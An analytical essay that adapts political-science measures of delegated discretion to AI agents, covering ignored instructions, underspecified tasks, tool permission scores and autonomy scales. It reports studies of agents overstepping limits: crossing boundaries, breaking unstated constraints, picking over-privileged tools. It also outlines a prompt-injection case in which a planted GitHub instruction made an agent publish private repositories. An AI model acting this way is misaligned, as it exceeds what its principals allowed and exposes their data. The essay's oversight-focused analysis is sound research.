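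When given eight constraints, one of the models satisfied individual constraints about 41 per cent of the time, but it satisfied all eight in only 5.7 per cent of its attempts. If the failures had been independent, it would have satisfied all eight in less than 0.1 per cent of attempts, so the failures must have clustered. An agent like this might follow its instructions on some requests and break several at once on others, a pattern that would not be visible in its average compliance.

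*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out that a model drops an instruction without producing an error message, so the principal may not notice. The paper also tests a remedy: having a model rewrite the list to group related instructions, merge duplicates and note which rule takes precedence in a conflict. Rewriting helped weak models considerably but did nothing for strong ones or made them slightly worse. The same rules can therefore constrain an agent more or less depending on their wording and the model that receives them.

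Repetition has a similar effect. *Instruction Capacity* reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90 to 100 per cent. The longer prompt constrains the model more, but not for the reason Huber and Shipan give, because the extra words add no new rule.

Most of this evidence concerns rules that someone can check in the finished text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes that following an instruction such as "read each file individually" leaves no trace in that text. Such rules resemble the procedures that legislatures impose on agencies, and testing them requires logs of the agent's actions, which Gloaguen and colleagues had. Success rates are also low in tests with realistic instructions. On AgentIF, which uses system prompts and requests from real agent applications, the best rates that *The Compliance Gap* cites are below 30 per cent.

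Poor compliance doesn't change an agent's formal discretion, but it makes long instructions weaker evidence that the agent makes few decisions of its own. When the agent ignores a rule, it makes a choice the rule was meant to settle, and the principal usually can't predict which choices those will be.

### Where a word count is still usable

Huber and colleagues' conditions suggest that instruction length could work as a measure of constraint in some settings. Suppose a retail chain has 200 branches that each edit the same refund template for the same agent. The branches use the same model, tools and approval settings. They all handle refunds regularly and lose money on bad ones, so a short text is unlikely to mean that the manager never had to think about refunds.

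A coder would count words only in sentences that state a rule, leaving out grants of discretion, product facts, tool manuals and repetitions. A branch with 900 words of rules probably gives its agent less choice than a branch with 90. A difference between 400 and 450 words would be very weak evidence of a difference in discretion, since one manager may just write longer sentences.

The researcher should also check a sample of each branch's logs to see whether the agent follows the rules, particularly in the branches with the most rules. Someone should read the shortest files in full, because one may contain only the rule "Never issue a refund yourself."

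## Discretion created by what instructions leave unsaid

"Never issue a refund yourself" settles a great deal in a few words, but the even shorter "Deal with refunds" settles almost nothing. The second instruction doesn't expressly give the agent any decision, so a coder using Epstein and O'Halloran's method could read it as a plain order, which would make the delegation ratio zero. A coder who read it as a grant would get a ratio of one. Neither reflects how many choices the shop has left open.

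These choices are the agent's implicit discretion.

### Where the gaps come from

Even the refund agent's 20 provisions leave gaps. No provision covers who pays the postage when a customer returns a broken mug. The term "wholesale accounts" is vague, since a café that orders 30 mugs a month through the ordinary website may or may not count as having a wholesale account. Two provisions conflict if a parcel with a $250 delivery charge never arrives, because one requires the agent to refund the charge and the other limits refunds to $200 per order.

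Unforeseen events can create discretion even where the wording is clear. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle eight months after the shop sold it. The 60-day limit rules out a refund, but the shop probably didn't have recalls in mind when it wrote the limit, so the agent has to decide whether to apply it.

The gaps are larger in Kolt's example of an agent told to make $1 million. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may pass work to other agents or how often it must consult the user.

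A principal who adds rules leaves fewer cases that no rule covers, but is likely to create more conflicts between rules. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off in the judgements that developers use to train chatbots. Annotators, who may be people or models, choose the better of two answers. Buyl and colleagues checked which answer each of 21 written principles favoured. The principles might agree, conflict or favour neither answer, and in the last two cases the annotator has to use discretion.

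Buyl and colleagues borrowed a list of principles from another project and had GPT-4o judge what each one implied for pairs of answers. In the two datasets they studied, principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. Where the principles agreed on one answer, human annotators had still preferred the other 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such cases as annotators misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that written principles can differ significantly from the ones people enforce. The annotators had not worked from this list, so that interpretation may be unfair to them.

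### Who fills the gap

American courts have changed their position on who should resolve an unclear statute. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency choose whether a "stationary source" of pollution in the Clean Air Act meant a whole plant or each piece of equipment. Courts afterwards accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous law, treating the ambiguity as an implicit delegation from Congress.

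The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The statute in that case did not expressly address whether herring boats had to pay for the observers they carried. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, although Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by using a word like "appropriate". The decision reduced agencies' implicit discretion without changing any statute, so an index coded from the statutes would give the same scores before and after it.

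An AI agent usually has something like the discretion that *Chevron* gave agencies to interpret ambiguous statutes, but no court checks that the agent's reading is reasonable. The agent resolves the ambiguity in an instruction when it acts, and the principal can correct its reading only after noticing it. Requiring the agent to ask whenever an instruction is unclear would return the choice to the principal, provided the agent recognises that the instruction is unclear.

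Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) apply this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and its designer hasn't thought about a vase in its path. A human employee would walk around the vase, because the law and social norms add unwritten duties to an employment contract. The robot has no such background unless someone supplies it.

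Kolt ranks this among the most important earlier work on the subject, but notes that it predates the current way of building agents. Agents now use language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing that contains many of these norms. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistic research that treats underspecification, or leaving details unstated, as a common feature of human language. A language model might therefore fill many gaps as a person would.

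### How models and agents fill gaps

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. The study used 20 requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its job.

In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and reliably met 70.7 per cent of them. They reliably met 22.9 per cent of requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

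Models that met an unstated requirement did not always keep meeting it after an update. When the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, one version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce it than the version before. Large drops after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may infer unstated requirements better. But an update can still change how an agent handles what the principal left unstated, even if the instructions stay the same.

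A wrong guess can do more damage when the agent acts on it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project, with 32 versions of each instruction. The correct action for each job stayed the same, but the versions differed in how clearly they stated it, how precisely they identified its target and how much harm a mistake could do. The agents ran without approval prompts.

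When the instruction identified the target exactly, agents did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, which fitted several objects, this share fell to 8.6 per cent. The agents became only slightly more cautious, acting in 59.5 per cent of runs instead of 70.9 per cent. The possible harm made almost no difference to whether they acted.

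Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs. The higher range in the abstract, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, counts only runs in which the agent did something. These figures come from small models and one larger one in a deliberately difficult test, and they don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

Some agents asked questions instead of guessing. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software but only 10.5 per cent in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier. If so, how much implicit discretion an agent exercises depends partly on software the principal may never have thought about.

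Agents can complete many more tasks with missing information if they can ask questions and get answers. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed two pieces of information from each of a set of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise complete. The share it completed at least once in three attempts fell from 100 to 38.7 per cent, then rose to 80.6 per cent when it could question a simulated user. But an agent that asks often may still be poor at judging when to ask. In the tests in *CLEAT* (2026), methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed.

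Agents respond differently depending on what is missing from their instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks either ambiguous or absent. They ran every version with five models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), 20,160 runs in total.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the intended constraints |
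|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents without a clear goal usually failed to finish, partly because some stopped to ask and nobody replied. Agents that weren't told the constraints finished as often as those that were, but none of their runs both completed the task and respected the limits the user had in mind.

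Huang and colleagues count these runs as failures, but the agent didn't disobey the rule, because it never received it. The instructions left it to choose, for example, whether to open a protected file, and it nearly always did what the principal would have forbidden. The tasks included tools for doing forbidden things, so 4.7 per cent is probably far too low for everyday work. Still, a missing constraint is easier to overlook than a missing goal, which a principal will usually notice because the work doesn't get done. When only a constraint is missing, the work looks finished.

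### Listing the decisions

Epstein and O'Halloran picture the choices behind a law as a tree, with basic decisions, such as who receives Social Security, at the top and details, such as when to post the cheques, at the bottom. Congress settles the upper part and leaves the rest to the agency, and the boundary differs from law to law. They use the tree to explain their theory, but their index counts provisions.

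A coder could turn the tree into a measure by listing the decisions that a task requires and marking the ones that the text settles. A decision stays on the list even if no provision mentions it, so silence affects the score. This is a constructed list for the refund agent:

| Decision | "Deal with refunds" | The 20 provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the complaint justify a refund? | Silent | Left to the agent |
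| Should the refund be full or partial? | Silent | Left to the agent |
| Must the customer return the item? | Silent | Left to the agent |
| What is the largest refund allowed? | Silent | Settled |
| How long do customers have to claim? | Silent | Settled |
| Where does the money go? | Silent | Settled |
| What language should the reply be in? | Silent | Settled |
| Who pays the return postage? | Silent | Silent |
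| Can someone who received the item as a gift claim? | Silent | Silent |
| Should the agent reconsider a request it has refused? | Silent | Silent |

Let $N$ be the number of decisions on the list, $G$ the number that the text expressly leaves to the agent, and $U$ the number on which it is silent or unclear. Then

$$\text{open share} = \frac{G+U}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{implicit share} = \frac{U}{N}$$

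The open share and the implicit share are both 1 for "Deal with refunds". For the longer configuration, with its 20 provisions, they are 0.60 and 0.30. The short instruction now scores higher, as it should. A coder who read it as a plain order would have given it a delegation ratio of zero, compared with 0.40 for the longer configuration.

The implicit share depends on the length of the list, and nobody knows how long the list should be. If a coder added ten details that the provisions don't mention, such as the hour at which to send a refund, the share would rise from 0.30 to 0.65. The coder should therefore draw up one list from records of past refunds before reading any configuration, and use it for every agent that does the same job.

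Weights could also make the score less sensitive to trivial decisions. Pu and colleagues had a language model rate each piece of information in a task from 0 to 1, first on whether the task would fail without it and then on whether an agent could guess it. They ranked the pieces by multiplying the first rating by one minus the second. With these weights, a decision rated 1 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second would count as 0.5, while the hour of the refund would count as zero. The ratings are a model's estimates, so people who know the work should check them.

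### Repeating the same instruction

Another way to measure implicit discretion is to give an agent the same instruction many times and see how much the results vary. Suppose the shop sends one complaint about a chipped mug to its agent 100 times, starting afresh each time. The agent gives a full refund in 70 runs, a partial refund in 20 and a replacement in 10. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is

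$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs with outcome $i$. Here,

$$H = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

The results are as varied as a choice among about 2.2 equally likely options, since $2^{1.16}$ is about 2.2. An agent that always did the same thing would score zero bits, which corresponds to one option.

The number depends on which outcomes the researcher treats as different. If every differently worded email counted separately, 100 runs could give as much as 6.6 bits. The result also depends on how many runs there are. A researcher who stopped after ten would have about a 35 per cent chance of never seeing the replacement. Some variation also comes from mistakes, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with an instruction that settles everything and see how much less the results vary.

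Pu and colleagues sort incomplete instructions in a similar way but don't calculate entropy. They removed information from workplace tasks, ran each altered task several times and compared the end states. Of 233 altered tasks, 146 always failed, 54 sometimes succeeded but gave varying results, and 15 reliably reached the intended result. In the remaining 18, the agents completed a different task from the original. For example, removing the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

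Those 18 tasks point to a serious flaw in this measure, since a consistent model can again look as if it had no choice. If the model gives full refunds in all 100 runs, the entropy is zero whether the shop ordered full refunds or never thought about the matter. This could happen often. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models often commit to one interpretation of an incomplete question instead of asking what the user meant.

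Pooling the results of several models solves only part of the problem. If one model always gives a full refund and another always sends a replacement, each scores zero alone, but their pooled results have an entropy of one bit. The pooled figure equals the models' average entropy plus a term for the differences between them. However, models can share defaults, and if every model on the market always gave full refunds, the pooled score would still be zero. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally ranked principles in a similar order.

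The list of decisions is therefore the better measure of what the principal left open, while repeated runs better show what the agent does with that discretion. Using both would also identify decisions that the instructions don't address but that come out the same in every run. The model's training probably settled those, so the developer has more influence over them than the shop does.

### Custom and known preferences

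A shop employee of ten years may know that the shop always pays the postage on broken goods, even though nobody has written this down. It would be odd to say that she has discretion over postage, because the owner would regard any other answer as a mistake. The reasoning in *Loper Bright* is similar. If an unclear statute has a best reading, the lack of clarity doesn't by itself give the agency a choice.

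Custom can reduce an AI agent's implicit discretion in the same way, but only if the agent can know the custom. The experiments suggest that models know general customs much better than local ones. Yang and colleagues think models guess format requirements well because these are fairly universal and developers have trained models to meet them. A particular shop's habits are unlikely to appear in the training data.

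A model's default also differs from a custom. If the model always makes customers pay the postage, they get a consistent policy that the shop never chose. To tell the two apart, a researcher could ask several experienced employees, separately, what the agent should do. If they agree about postage but disagree about gifts and refused requests, the coder can mark postage as settled by custom. The implicit share then falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The researcher should report both figures, because the lower one assumes the agent knows what the employees know.

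Known preferences raise the same issue. An owner who has changed three partial refunds to full ones this month has given the agent a reason to offer full refunds. If the agent saves a note about this, a coder can read and score it. If the agent starts each day with no record of the corrections, its instructions leave as much unsaid as before. Even a good record may be ambiguous, since the owner might have given full refunds only because those three customers were regulars.

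## Permissions and tools as limits on what an agent can do

The refund agent's tools and permissions determine what it can do, and notes and local custom affect which of those things it chooses. A language model only produces text, so to act, it writes a request to use a tool, such as one to refund $40 on a certain order. A separate program then carries out the request or refuses it.

Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes an MCP server as a program that offers tools, each with a name, a description, a definition of the inputs it accepts and sometimes labels describing its effects. The application the user works in, called the host, runs the model and forwards the model's requests.

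The simplest way for a principal to limit an agent is to withhold a tool, but this works only if no other tool gives access to the same thing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access key. A principal can also restrict a tool's inputs, for example by making a refund tool reject any amount above $200.

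What an agent can do also depends on the account its tools use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses GitHub with a common type of broad access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (a project's store of files) that its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but if the user can access 50 repositories, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository.

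Other limits apply to the agent as a whole. An allowlist blocks everything the agent isn't explicitly permitted to use. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested limits, starting with a sandbox around the running program, then restrictions on files and network access, and then caps on requests and spending.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A limit, such as not letting a coding agent merge changes, is more dependable when software enforces it than when it appears only in the instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an agent that buys flights. It proposes having a booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit, rather than putting the card details and budget in the prompt.

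South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. Software can easily make a folder read-only, but it can't easily check whether an agent is drafting a financial report and doing nothing else. They would therefore enforce resource limits in software and use written instructions to narrow the task further. They don't think written instructions are reliable enough alone, partly because the meaning of a term like "sensitive data" depends on context.

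Some settings that look like limits are not enforced. MCP lets a server label a tool as destructive, but the label protects the user only if the host acts on it, for example by asking for confirmation. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry and found that only 12.9 per cent had a meaningful label indicating whether they were destructive.

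According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the permissions field in a skill file restricts nothing, so a skill can access far more than it lists. Android, by contrast, blocked anything an app hadn't requested, so developers requested more permissions than their apps needed. A coder should record a permission as a limit only after checking that some software blocks requests outside it.

An enforced limit can also be badly chosen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds tried three ways of controlling an agent. Policies that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either of the other two methods, one of which was approving actions as they came up.

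### A structural measure

A structural measure scores what the software lets an agent do, whatever its instructions say. Parkinson and colleagues provide a starting point by defining an agent's effective authority as the set of pairs of operations and resources that it can bring about. A coder could turn this into a score in four steps:

1. List the agent's tools.
2. Split each tool into operations, since one messaging tool may both read and send.
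3. Note what each operation can reach through the account behind it.
4. Weight each operation by how hard its effects are to undo ($u$) and how large they can be ($s$).

The score is the sum over all operations:

$$S = \sum_i u_i s_i$$

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The same spacing can serve here. Let $u$ be 1 if an operation changes nothing, 3 if the shop can undo it and 9 if it can't. Let $s$ be 1 if a single use affects one customer, 3 if it affects many and 9 if it can affect the whole business. The refund agent might then have these tools, which are invented:

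| Tool | Operation | $u$ | $s$ | $u \times s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Read an order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orders | Mark an item as returned | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Payments | Refund up to $200, a cap that the payment system enforces | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Replacements | Order a replacement | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Messages | Read a customer's message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Messages | Send a reply | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Log | Add an entry | 3 | 1 | 3 |
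| Requests | Close a request | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Requests | Pass a request to a colleague | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fraud check | Run the check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 36 |

Suppose the shop gives the agent a command line, a tool that runs any command on the shop's server. The agent could then read every file (9 points), destroy every record and its backups (81), send the files anywhere (81) and use the stored payment key to issue refunds of any size (81). This one tool adds 252 points, while fifty narrow tools that each look up one fact about one order add 50.

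| Configuration | Number of tools | Structural score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 36 |
| With fifty lookup tools | 57 | 86 |
| With a command line on the shop's server | 8 | 288 |
| With a command line in a sandbox that has no network and only disposable files | 8 | 40 |

The 288 is a minimum, since nobody can list everything a command line can do. A sandboxed command line adds only 4 points, for reading and changing files that don't matter, so the coder needs to know what a tool can access as well as its type. Permission to run any Python script should also count as a command line, since Anthropic includes both among the broad permissions that Claude Code's auto mode suspends.

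Software can help list the capabilities that tools give an agent. *AgentBound* (2025) tested a program that works out which of 17 capabilities, such as running commands, a tool server uses. The program agreed with human-written lists on 787 of 816 entries across 48 servers, and it matched the whole list for 28 of those servers. The first figure probably makes the task look easier than it is, because many entries only record that a server lacks a capability.

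Reversibility is harder to judge. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes, with 62.1 per cent in the lowest, which covers reading, and 21.5 per cent in the highest. The highest class includes sending content to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. A tool's class can depend on its inputs. For example, a file editor leaves the file unchanged when it only previews an edit.

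The classes are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, the new rating matched the original class in only 75 cases and was higher in 67. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen a change or who could reverse it. Even restoring a backup may not fully undo an action, because it can erase what a colleague has added to the file since.

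Coders will therefore disagree about $u$, but some comparisons come out the same however they code the disputed cases. If the shop could easily recover a mistaken refund, the agent's score would fall from 36 to 30, which is still far below the 288 for the agent with a command line.

The measure also scores only one use of each tool, although an agent may use it hundreds of times a day. An agent that respects a $200 cap on each of 500 orders can still pay out $100,000. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) reports tests in which checks on individual actions approved every action, yet the total risk exceeded the limit by up to 48 times. A coder should therefore record whether any limit applies to the total. The system proposed in *Provable Authority* sets such a limit and reserves part of the remaining allowance before each action, so two simultaneous payments can't use the same money.

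### Budgets and jurisdiction

Statutes also contain structural limits. An agency with authority over drinking water can't set railway fares, however loosely Congress words its mandate. A spending cap limits what an agency can do under every other provision. But Epstein and O'Halloran's index gives a spending cap no more weight than a reporting duty, and it has no category for the boundaries of an agency's jurisdiction.

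This omission matters more for AI agents. The refund agent's discretion index is 0.26 in all four configurations in the table above, because its 20 written provisions don't change. If the coder counted the command line as one new provision that delegates, the index would rise only to 0.28, while the structural score would be eight times as high.

The structural score can't replace the index. Suppose an owner tells an agent to arrange a trip however it likes, but gives it only a tool for reading a calendar. Its delegation ratio is 1, although it can't book anything. Another agent might have full control of a company's bank account but instructions that specify every payment. A researcher should report both measures, because the structural score shows how much an agent could do with its permissions and tools, and the index shows how many decisions its instructions leave open.

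A court can strike down a rule that exceeds an agency's jurisdiction, but usually after the agency has made it, whereas a payment system can block an AI agent's $500 refund before it goes through.

### How much access agents have beyond their needs

Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, giving each person or program only the access their work requires. People often failed to do this even before AI agents became common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

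*SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another, so a permission list alone can't show whether an agent has too much access. Similarly, figures on tools alone show how much agents could do, but not how much of it they needed to do.

Agents' reach appears to have grown quickly. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied 177,436 publicly available MCP tools. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, rose from 41 to 50 per cent. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because Stein had to assume that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it.

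Many of these tools have few safeguards. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 plugins and found that 1,438 used the network and 1,237 used system resources, usually with few or no barriers between the plugin and the rest of the computer. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found hundreds of tools on the public internet that offered a command line to anyone who could connect.

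An agent can also gain new capabilities without any action by its principal. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all hosts make new tools available as soon as a server adds them. If an update adds a tool that deletes repositories, the agent can use it even though the principal never approved it. Every structural score should therefore include the date on which it was assessed.

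Excess access matters more because some agents often use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three modest tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the models chose a powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

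Temporary faults made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it used one in 35 tasks after two less powerful tools had failed. An agent's permissions may therefore seem harmless until its tools fail.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated the test with labels showing how powerful each tool was. The labels reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, they mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the less powerful ones had failed. Labels are therefore a useful addition to enforced limits but a poor substitute for them.

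### Proposals for tighter authorisation

When a person lets a calendar app read bookings from an airline's site, the two services often use a standard called OAuth. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth to AI agents with a signed delegation token that would identify the user and the agent, state what the agent may do, and specify when the permission expires or how to revoke it. They also suggest having a language model translate a request such as "read the project folders but not the financial ones" into formal rules, which the user would check. A coder could score such a token much more easily than a prompt because it would list the agent's permissions in a fixed format.

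Parkinson and colleagues propose permissions that change during a task. An agent would start with little access and borrow more for limited periods, drawing on a budget that refills over time. In their simulated example, an agent fixing a failed software build borrows the right to change files for six minutes. A structural score for such an agent would need to account for how long it holds each permission, since six minutes of access is different from a year of it. The design is untested, and the example uses invented settings.

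*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on authorisation and identifies two main unsolved problems: enforcing rules at the moment an agent uses a tool, and limiting what an agent can do when it combines permissions.

### Forbidden powers, combined tools and chains of agents

A principal may grant a permission but forbid some uses of it. Suppose the $200 limit is only in the refund agent's instructions, while the payment system accepts refunds of any size. The payment operation then scores 81 instead of 9, and the total rises from 36 to 108. The coder should report both totals, because the 72-point difference shows how much of the limit depends on the model obeying its instructions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) deals with this kind of problem, in which an agent uses valid permissions for something the user never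 meant to allow.

Combining permissions creates a risk that an additive score misses. Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack needed untrusted input, private data and a way to send or change something outside. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid any session from having all three, and would make access more expensive as a session approached that point. If $\phi$ is the share of the three that the session has had so far, the cost of additional access is multiplied by

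$$\frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would complete the set.

The refund agent already has all three, since it reads messages from strangers, looks up customers' orders and sends replies. These permissions add 11 points to its score, and they would add the same 11 points in total if three unconnected agents each had one. A coder should therefore record dangerous combinations separately. The shop could reduce the danger by letting the agent open only the orders of the customer who wrote in, so a malicious message could expose little beyond the sender's own data.

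Splitting the work between agents doesn't remove the problem if they can pass information to each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough in this case, because permissions that look reasonable for each agent can be excessive for the group. The coder should therefore score connected agents together.

An agent may also create sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues expect authority to narrow as it passes from the user to an agent and then to its sub-agents, but current systems don't guarantee this. *AIP* (2026) notes that OAuth confirms who is making the final request but doesn't record the chain of delegation behind it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test in which models that managed sub-agents tended to give them too much access to files.

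Anthropic describes a related difficulty in which a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction as though the user had written it, so everything in it appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the task can still be identified as the agent's choice.

Ten sub-agents that each have their own limit of $5,000 a day can spend $50,000 between them. Parkinson and colleagues and the AESP protocol both prevent this by making sub-agents share their parent's budget, so that together they can spend no more than a single agent could.

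An agent may be able to do more than its permission list allows, as incidents in 2026 showed when agents acted beyond their authorised limits. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their proposal, which can count only the access it has issued and misses credentials that tools already hold. A coder can reduce the gap by looking for passwords and access keys in everything the agent can read. For example, if a colleague had pasted the shop's payment key into the notes on an order, the refund agent could read the key and send it to a customer, but a coder could not tell this from its permission list.

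## Levels of autonomy compared with discretion indices

The refund agent's permissions limit what it can access, but a shop may also want to know how much of the work its staff still do. Researchers and companies usually describe this with a scale of autonomy levels, where a higher level generally means less human involvement.

Such ladders are older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the sixth, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At the top level, the computer acts without regard to the human. Epstein and O'Halloran's list also separates approval from veto, but their index gives both the same weight, whereas the ladder places veto one level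 higher.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this approach in 2000 by giving separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A refund agent that assesses every complaint by itself but leaves the decision to a clerk would rank high on the first two functions and low on the others.

The best-known scale of autonomy levels is probably the one for driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, and at Level 3 the driver must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car never needs a driver to take over but works only in certain conditions, such as one city. A Level 5 car works wherever a person could drive. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 therefore expands where the car can drive itself without further reducing what the human does.

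### Scales for AI agents

K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang wrote the five-level scale that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They name each level after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
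| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs, and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent asked to write a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At Level 3 the agent might ask the user what the report should contain. At Level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, and at Level 5 it writes the report without asking. The model, tools and surroundings are the same at every level.

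They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. Its structural score, as defined in the previous section, would also be low because it can only use a calculator.

Other scales use the same words for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. On one, a system with "restricted autonomy" can do a single automated task, and a system with "partial autonomy" can do a range of them. An agent that only processes invoices would therefore rank near the bottom, even if it worked all night unattended. On Morris and colleagues' scale, a "consultant" is a level 2 AI that works only when a human calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent takes the initiative. The term "consultant-level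 agent" is therefore ambiguous in a contract that doesn't name the scale.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy from permission. An agent may have permission to take part in a payment, but its autonomy level may still require approval before it acts. The levels are observing (A0), recommending (A1), acting after approval (A2), acting alone within set limits (A3) and passing limited authority to other agents (A4). Because A4 adds a new power, it's unclear where to place an agent that can hand work to sub-agents but needs approval for everything it does itself.

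*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The resulting profile can distinguish two agents that have the same autonomy but very different power to do harm. However, it describes only the agent, not the terms on which a particular principal employs it.

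### Anthropic's measure of its own research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, presents a scale that rates tasks instead of agents. Its title refers to O\*NET, the American database of occupations and their tasks. The paper divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective".

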